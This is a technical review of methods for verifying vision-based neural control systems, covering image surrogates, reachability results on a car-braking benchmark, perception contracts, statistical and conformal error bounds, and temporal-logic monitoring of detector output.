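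Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time, even for a car that was almost stationary 60 metres from the obstacle. At 0.3 m/s the car moves 1.5 centimetres in a step, which is enough to touch the next cell, and the analysis then treats that whole cell as reachable. If the speed also stays in its lowest row, the analysis moves the car one cell closer at every step, so the car reaches the obstacle after about 100 steps. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 (38.7%) unresolved.

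The car covers more ground between roundings when its controller acts less often. Only 7.4% of the cells remained unresolved at 10 actions a second, and 3.5% at five, though the slower controllers crashed from slightly more cells. Cai and colleagues also tested a colour version with a transformer, and 7.8% of its cells remained unresolved.

### One image per state

Latents give the solver more freedom, which makes bounds looser. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a GAN's latents harm verification because they have no physical meaning. Nobody knows which range corresponds to real conditions, so engineers choose a wide one, and the generator produces images that the camera never would. Their deterministic world model has no latents and generates one image for each state.

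Its training compares the generated image with the real one, and also compares the actions the controller takes on each. On a car in the simulator CARLA and three standard control problems, the image error was 3 to 17 times lower than for a GAN. For the same starting boxes, the bounds on how well the system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

Part of this gain comes from covering fewer conditions. A proof with one image per state applies to only one set of lighting and weather conditions, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that large changes in lighting may be a problem for the model. When they gave very large weight to matching the controller's actions, the actions stayed accurate but the images became much worse, so the model fitted the controller rather than the camera. Retraining the controller may then require a new surrogate.

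Geng and colleagues also measured how much of the looseness comes from the vision part, meaning the generator and the controller. They replaced the bounds on both with action ranges found by sampling, so that only the plant's equations added error. Averaged over the boxes they tested, the vision part caused between 67% and 78% of the looseness, depending on the benchmark. Its share was smallest for tiny starting boxes, whose images hardly vary.

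### A world model with a sun

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latents but gives them physical meaning. In its colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 degrees at the horizon to 90 degrees overhead, so the box Z describes a set of conditions that is easy to interpret. The solver may choose a new height at every step, which is sound but includes sequences in which the sun's height changes abruptly between steps.

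The model first turns the state into a coarse grid of 4 × 4 cells with 32 values each, then doubles the resolution three times to get an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The latent enters near the end, where it rescales and shifts each channel:

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z).

Here h is the picture computed so far, and γ and β are affine functions of z. The model applies this formula once to its last internal layer and once to the image itself. The state therefore determines most of the geometry, while the sun mainly changes colours and brightness.

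The verifier uses the McCormick inequalities to bound γ(z) · h, the product of two unknowns. If γ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and h between 0 and 1, the bounds are off by at most 0.1. Splitting the cell of states narrows the range of h and reduces this error. Akinwande and colleagues built the rest of the model from layers that verifiers already handle well. They avoided layer normalisation, for example, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

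The colour model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on one H100 graphics processor. Its data came from 240 simulated drives in CARLA, each with a fixed sun, and 50 of them were used only for testing. The next table compares generated images with test images by root mean square error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

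| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | Error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN of Katz and colleagues, simplified | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
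| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The braking comparison somewhat favours the world models because their training objective included structural similarity, the colour model received each test image's true sun height, and the GANs were trained on different, unpublished data. The taxiing benchmark favours the simplified GAN, whose training data included the test images, but the world model still did better.

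### Resolving the braking benchmark

The verification procedure checks the 10,000 cells with several methods, starting with those that need the least computation. It first simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting states and latents per cell. If the car crashes in any of them, the cell counts as unsafe, even if it also contains safe states. For the remaining cells, the procedure bounds the car's states one step at a time, with methods related to CLIPPER's, and splits a cell where the bounds are too loose. If that fails, it bounds several steps at once. As a last resort, it works backwards from a collision, as FABRIC does.

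| Surrogate | Verifier | GPU-hours | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The procedure completely resolved the grey benchmark, and nearly all of the 3,868 previously open cells turned out to be safe. Backward analysis proved the most cells safe, 3,774. Step-by-step bounds proved 2,208, and splitting and tuning them proved another 551. Bounding several steps at once proved only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it helped so little.

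Compute time was very uneven across the cells. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved took less than 10 GPU-hours, and the remaining cells took about 1,030. Together they would take one H100 43 days, even though the plant is linear with only two state variables and the images are very small.

On the colour version, the procedure resolved almost 82% of the cells and left 1,825 open, 1,822 of which it had not yet analysed. If these behave like the last cells of the grey benchmark, finishing will take about 3,600 GPU-hours in all. Akinwande and colleagues describe the colour benchmark as previously unverified, which is true of the version with 20 actions a second. The transformer result of Cai and colleagues was for an easier version with 10 actions a second.

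The complete result uses the old grey GAN as its surrogate, which has the lowest similarity score in the table and latents without physical meaning. Only the incomplete result uses the world model with the sun.

The colour result was also obtained with a convolutional perception network, which is easier to bound than the benchmark's own attention-based network. With 10 GPU-hours for each network, the procedure proved 120 cells for the convolutional network, 55 for an attention network of similar size and 10 for the original. However, the original was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the other two.

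Akinwande and colleagues compute the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim that these are sound against rounding errors.

### The gap between surrogate and camera

All these proofs are about the surrogate. If the real camera can produce an image in state s that g(s, z) does not match for any z in Z, the proof does not cover that image. Serrano and colleagues called their networks correct "modulo the learned decoder", and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. Estornell and colleagues object to learned surrogates in general for the same reason, because the sets computed with them may omit states that the real system can reach.

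A smaller latent box makes the proof easier but covers fewer images. Katz and colleagues first let their latents range from −1 to 1, then cut the range to ±0.8 after noticing strange artefacts in images near its edges. When latents have no meaning, it is hard to tell which images a smaller box leaves out. When a latent is the sun's height, a box from 30 to 90 degrees clearly leaves out the evening, but the model still leaves out rain, fog and every other variation that is not a latent.

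Katz and colleagues also proposed measuring the gap by using a solver to find, for each training image, the closest image that the generator can produce in the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black. The method exposed a fault in one of their generators, which produced only stretches of runway between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that generator would not have accounted for the dashes.

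One could try to close the gap by adding a ball of pixel changes around every generated image, as Santa Cruz and colleagues do with their noise budget. The balls would have to cover every real image, including those nobody has recorded. For the colour braking model, even the typical error of 0.118 in each of 3,072 numbers adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 6.5. A ball with that radius allows 14 pixels to turn from black to white, and a distant car may cover fewer pixels.

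Comparing actions instead of images is less demanding, because many pixel errors do not affect the controller. For their braking system, Geng and colleagues found that the brake command (from 0 to 1) differed by 0.025 on average between generated and real images. If one could prove that the difference never exceeds 0.1, it could go into the disturbance set E. In the braking model of Akinwande and colleagues, full braking adds 5.4 m/s² of deceleration, so the disturbance would be at most 0.54 m/s². But the published figures are averages over test images, and an average does not rule out a rare image on which the car fails to brake. Some researchers instead assume a limit on the perception network's error, which removes the images from the query.

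Geng and colleagues compared whole runs from 20 starts per benchmark and found that the states differed by less than 1% of their range on the three standard control problems and by 4.5% on the braking system. They suggest turning such comparisons into a statistical bound on the difference, which would hold with high probability rather than certainty.

The "real" images in these comparisons mostly come from simulators as well. The taxiing images are from the flight simulator X-Plane, and both recent world models were trained on simulated braking in CARLA. So even with a perfect surrogate, the proof would apply only to the simulator. Santa Cruz and colleagues did test their estimator on images from a physical event camera, which records changes in brightness, and its errors on a traffic sign stayed within the certified bound.

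Geometric surrogates also produce images that differ from real ones, since real lenses distort and real runways have skid marks. But their assumptions are easier to list and check than the errors of an image generator, which are spread over thousands of weights. For example, an engineer can measure a camera's focal length or the width of a runway.

A crash found with a surrogate may also be spurious. To check, an engineer can replay it with the simulator's own images. If the car stops in time, the images from that run can help retrain the generator.

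## Stating what a perception network must get right

A camera surrogate supplies the images in the query, but the query also needs a condition that the network must meet on them. For the rule "if a pedestrian is in the image, brake", nobody can write this condition as a formula over pixels. The safety of the whole car is much easier to state. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, point out that a lane is hard to define by pixel thresholds, while "the car stays in its lane" is an ordinary condition on the car's position. In place of a formula over pixels, engineers can assume a limit on the perception network's error, estimate error probabilities from data, or train a second network to decide whether a pedestrian is present.

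### Perception contracts

A perception contract is an assumed bound on how far the network's estimate may lie from the truth, as a function of the state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two things of a contract for a system with an invariant R:

- *Conformance:* in every state in R and every environment considered, the network's estimate lies within the contract.
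- *Correctness:* from every state in R, any estimate that the contract allows leads to a next state in R.

The correctness query treats the estimation error as a disturbance and includes no images or perception network. The proof for the crosswind car did the same with its fixed sensor error of 0.25. Whether the perception network meets its contract still depends on the camera, so a contract separates that problem from the control loop but does not solve it.

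Suppose a car has to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre of its lane. Let y be its true offset and ŷ the camera's estimate. In each step the controller shifts the car by −ŷ/2, and the wind shifts it by some w between −0.2 and 0.2:

y′ = y − ŷ/2 + w.

Suppose also that the error is at most 0.1 metres at the centre and that this limit rises linearly to 0.4 metres at an offset of 1.5:

|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.1 + 0.2 · |y|.

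Half of this error reaches the next position, so

|y′| ≤ |y|/2 + (0.1 + 0.2 · |y|)/2 + 0.2 = 0.6 · |y| + 0.25.

If the car's offset is 1.5 metres, its offset after one step is at most 1.15 metres, so it never leaves the permitted strip. Over many steps the bound shrinks towards 0.625 metres.

A MILP can encode this contract with one 0/1 variable for the sign of y, because the contract's only kink is at y = 0. If a ReLU network replaces the rule −ŷ/2, its unstable neurons add their own variables. A curve such as 0.1 + (2/15) · y² might describe the error better. It equals the linear limit at the centre and at 1.5 metres and is lower in between, but its y² term makes the query polynomial. Secants can replace the curve, since they lie above it and a contract only has to bound the error from above.

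| Assumed limit on the error | Offset the bound shrinks to | Query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 everywhere | 0.80 m | MILP, no extra 0/1 variable |
| 0.1 + 0.2 · \|y\| | 0.63 m | MILP, one extra variable |
| Two secants of the curve on each side | 0.56 m | MILP, two extra variables |
| The curve itself | 0.54 m | Polynomial |

Two secants on each side give most of the curve's benefit without leaving linear arithmetic.

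### Working back from the safety requirement

Hsieh and colleagues start from the safety requirement and compute how much error it permits. Their main example is an electric car in the simulator Gazebo. LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, supplies estimates of the car's offset d and heading error ψ. The controller steers by the angle

ψ + arctan(K · d/v),

up to a limit, where K is a constant and v the speed. They divided the offsets up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they fitted a linear function from the true values to LaneNet's estimates, using at least 300 images. This function captures systematic bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far to the left. Gurobi then searched for the estimate closest to the fitted value that would make the car's tracking error grow in the next step. The contract allows every estimate closer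 than that.

Hsieh and colleagues then combined the contract with the C code for the controller and the car's motion, and checked the result with CBMC, a verifier for C programs. This second check is useful because Gurobi still replaced sines with fixed approximations in 2021.

They could only measure conformance on sample images. With the smallest cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates met the contract in several cells, but very few did in a band of cells through the centre. The tracking error there is close to zero, so almost any mistake in the estimate increases it, just as an offset below 0.625 metres can increase in the example above. A requirement that lets small errors grow up to some limit would suit these states better.

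The 90% is not the probability that the car is safe, because Hsieh and colleagues spread their test images evenly over positions and environments, and a car does not encounter these evenly in real driving.

### Correcting estimates while driving

A contract can also help during a drive. If the camera's estimate is 0.7 metres, the linear contract above implies that the true offset is between 0.5 and 1.0 metres. Miao and colleagues have the controller act as if the car were in the riskiest of the possible states, which here is 1.0 metres. They prove that this keeps the system safe if the contract holds and every action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is plausible for braking but can fail for steering, because a turn that brings a car back from the left edge of its lane could take a car near the right edge out of the lane.

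A test of the method in the driving simulator CARLA used a car that keeps its lane behind another vehicle. LaneNet located the lane, and the object detector YOLO located the vehicle ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with bad weather. The correction made 33 of these safe, and the runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

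Miao and colleagues learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of states and estimates. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose random weights give a range of answers for the same input. The learned sets contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to states outside the sets. The results also depended on the controller. With the same learned sets, the correction prevented failure in all 15 bad-weather scenarios for one controller but only six for another.

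### From error rates to the probability of an accident

If conformance cannot be proved, one can estimate how often it holds. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automatic landing, does this with random samples and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the gap between the measured rate and the true one. The inequality requires about 23,000 samples for 99% confidence that the true rate is at most one percentage point below the measured one.

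The rate at which a contract holds is measured per image, while safety concerns whole runs. If a contract holds for 99% of images and violations are independent, only about 60% of 50-step runs are free of violations. If violations cluster, more runs are free of them, but the system may be more likely to become unsafe in the runs that have them.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate the probability of an accident from such rates. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position and heading. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often TaxiNet confuses one class of states with another, based on 11,108 images. The heading has three classes:

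| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers five classes of position. The tables and simple models of the controller and the aircraft together form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees.

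Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and points straight ahead. With probability 0.842 · 0.304 = 0.256, TaxiNet gets the position right but estimates that the aircraft points left, so the controller turns right. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and points right. With probability 0.339 · 0.107 = 0.036, TaxiNet then estimates that it is on the line and points left. The controller turns right again, and the heading exceeds the limit. This path alone has a probability of about 0.9%.

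PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a query over 30 steps. The rates are only estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the result, but they could not compute these beyond four steps within two hours. The intervals also leave out any kind of error that did not occur in the data. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but if its true rate for that error were 0.14%, a sample of that size would still contain no such errors about one time in twenty.

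The Markov chain also treats each error as independent of the last, which matters for the safeguard they added. Rules based on the activity of TaxiNet's neurons reject images on which it is likely to be wrong, and the system then takes another image. About 82% of images passed. Accuracy on these was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 66% for position, up from 62%. If rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. In fog or low sun, though, the next image would probably be rejected for the same reason as the last.

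*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this problem by building separate tables for bright and dark images, so an analysis can keep the lighting fixed for a whole scenario instead of resampling it at each step.

### Conformal bounds for whole runs

Conformal prediction does not assume that errors are independent from step to step. It takes the largest perception error from each of, say, 99 runs and sorts these values from smallest to largest. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th value.

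A single error limit for the whole state space can be very loose. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the states into regions and compute a limit for each. The chance that any limit fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, so they divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the regions. With seven equal shares and 1,500 runs, each limit is the tenth-largest error recorded in its region. A genetic algorithm chooses the regions, giving more weight to early steps because errors there have longer to accumulate.

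The limits then enter an ordinary reachability analysis as disturbances. If they hold throughout a run, the state stays inside the computed sets. The probability that the state stays inside is therefore at least 95% over random starts and errors. The contract is constant within each region and therefore piecewise linear, but Geng and colleagues used a later version of Verisig rather than a MILP solver.

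They compared their regions with an earlier method that sets a separate limit for each time step. One test was Mountain Car with a network that estimates the car's position from blurred images. The other was a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to steer around a corner. The table shows the settings with the smallest reachable sets.

| System | Limits depend on | Total size of the sets | Guaranteed distance to the wall | Hours |
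|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 90 steps | State, 7 regions | 4.36 | – | 256 |
| Mountain Car, 90 steps | Time | 5.51 | – | 48 |
| Racing car, 50 steps | State, 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 21.0 cm | 213 |
| Racing car, 50 steps | Time | 2.47 m² | 19.8 cm | 196 |

The regions clearly helped on Mountain Car but made verification five times slower. A set that overlaps two regions splits into two branches, and Verisig has to follow both. With only two regions, the sets were far larger than those of the time-based method. On the racing car, the gain was small. Most of its branches came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to keep at most 25 at a time, which cut verification time to 49 hours but reduced the guaranteed distance to the wall to 9 centimetres.

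A 95% guarantee allows one run in twenty to leave the computed sets, though such a run need not end in an accident. A 99.999% guarantee would need at least 99,999 calibration runs with one region, and about 700,000 if the allowed error is split equally among seven regions. The guarantee averages over starting positions, so it could hold even if the car failed every time from a rare one. It does not carry over to a new controller, which would visit different states, or to thicker fog. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step to validate such a guarantee for the setting where the system will run.

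### A network as the predicate

Contracts suit quantities such as an offset or a distance. For "a pedestrian is present", Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network as part of the specification. Their example is a stop sign. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a network trained only to detect stop signs. The claim is that for every image x,

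if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The solver searches for a single image for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something else. If both are ReLU networks, the query stays in linear arithmetic, and the neurons of g add to the solving time in the same way as those of f. Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to accept several networks at once without substantial changes to its core.

Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 queries on a laptop, using small images of digits and traffic signs and networks with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons. One kind of query tested whether a classifier recognises every image that a specialised detector assigns to a given class. For the digits, the solver found violations in every case except one, which timed out. For the traffic signs, it proved the claim for all the classifiers. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of 16 × 16 pixels explains this.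 A detector that never outputs "yes" would also make the claim true, so one should check separately that the detector accepts at least some images.

Because x can be any combination of pixels, many violations are images that no camera would take. In one test without a second network, the counterexamples looked like random noise. Xie and colleagues then added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical images, and considered only images that it reproduced closely. The counterexamples then resembled digits, but the proof no longer covered real images that the autoencoder reproduces badly, which may include the unusual ones that matter most. A camera surrogate could restrict the images instead, but it has the same weakness.

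An "unsatisfiable" answer proves that f brakes whenever g detects a stop sign. If g misses a sign half hidden by a branch, the proof does not show that f brakes for it. If g mistakes a red balloon for a sign, the solver may report a violation where f was right to drive on. Missed signs are the dangerous error, and they are most likely to go unnoticed if both networks learned from the same pictures. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks as a common reference.

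### Logics for recorded video

A rule about one image cannot express that a pedestrian should not vanish from one frame to the next. Mohammad Hekmatnejad, Georgios Fainekos and colleagues developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic for such requirements. It combines the operators of temporal logic with quantifiers over detected objects and with operations on regions of the image, such as intersection. One could write, for example:

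Whenever the network detects a pedestrian with confidence above 0.8 and away from the edge of the image, the next frame must contain a detected pedestrian whose box overlaps the first box by at least half.

On a recording, every term in this formula has a known value. If a box is 40 pixels wide and the box in the next frame is the same size but 4 pixels to the right, they share 36 of the 44 columns they cover together. This is an overlap of 82%, so the pair passes. A monitor repeats this calculation for each pair of frames, and its running time grows only polynomially for a large part of the logic.

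To prove the formula for all runs, a solver would have to search over every video the camera could record. The query would need a surrogate that generates moving people as well as roads. It would also need a copy of the detector for each frame, so ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second would take 300 copies of a network that typically has millions of weights. Detectors also sort and filter their boxes, so the number of objects changes from frame to frame, but a query for a network solver has a fixed list of variables. For these reasons, engineers use the logic to monitor recorded or simulated drives.

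Monitoring can reveal many mistakes without anyone labelling the video, because a detected pedestrian who disappears for one frame violates the formula whether or not a pedestrian was really there. But a pedestrian the network never detects doesn't violate the formula, so finding that error requires someone to mark the pedestrians in the recording. Even then, the result applies only to that recording.
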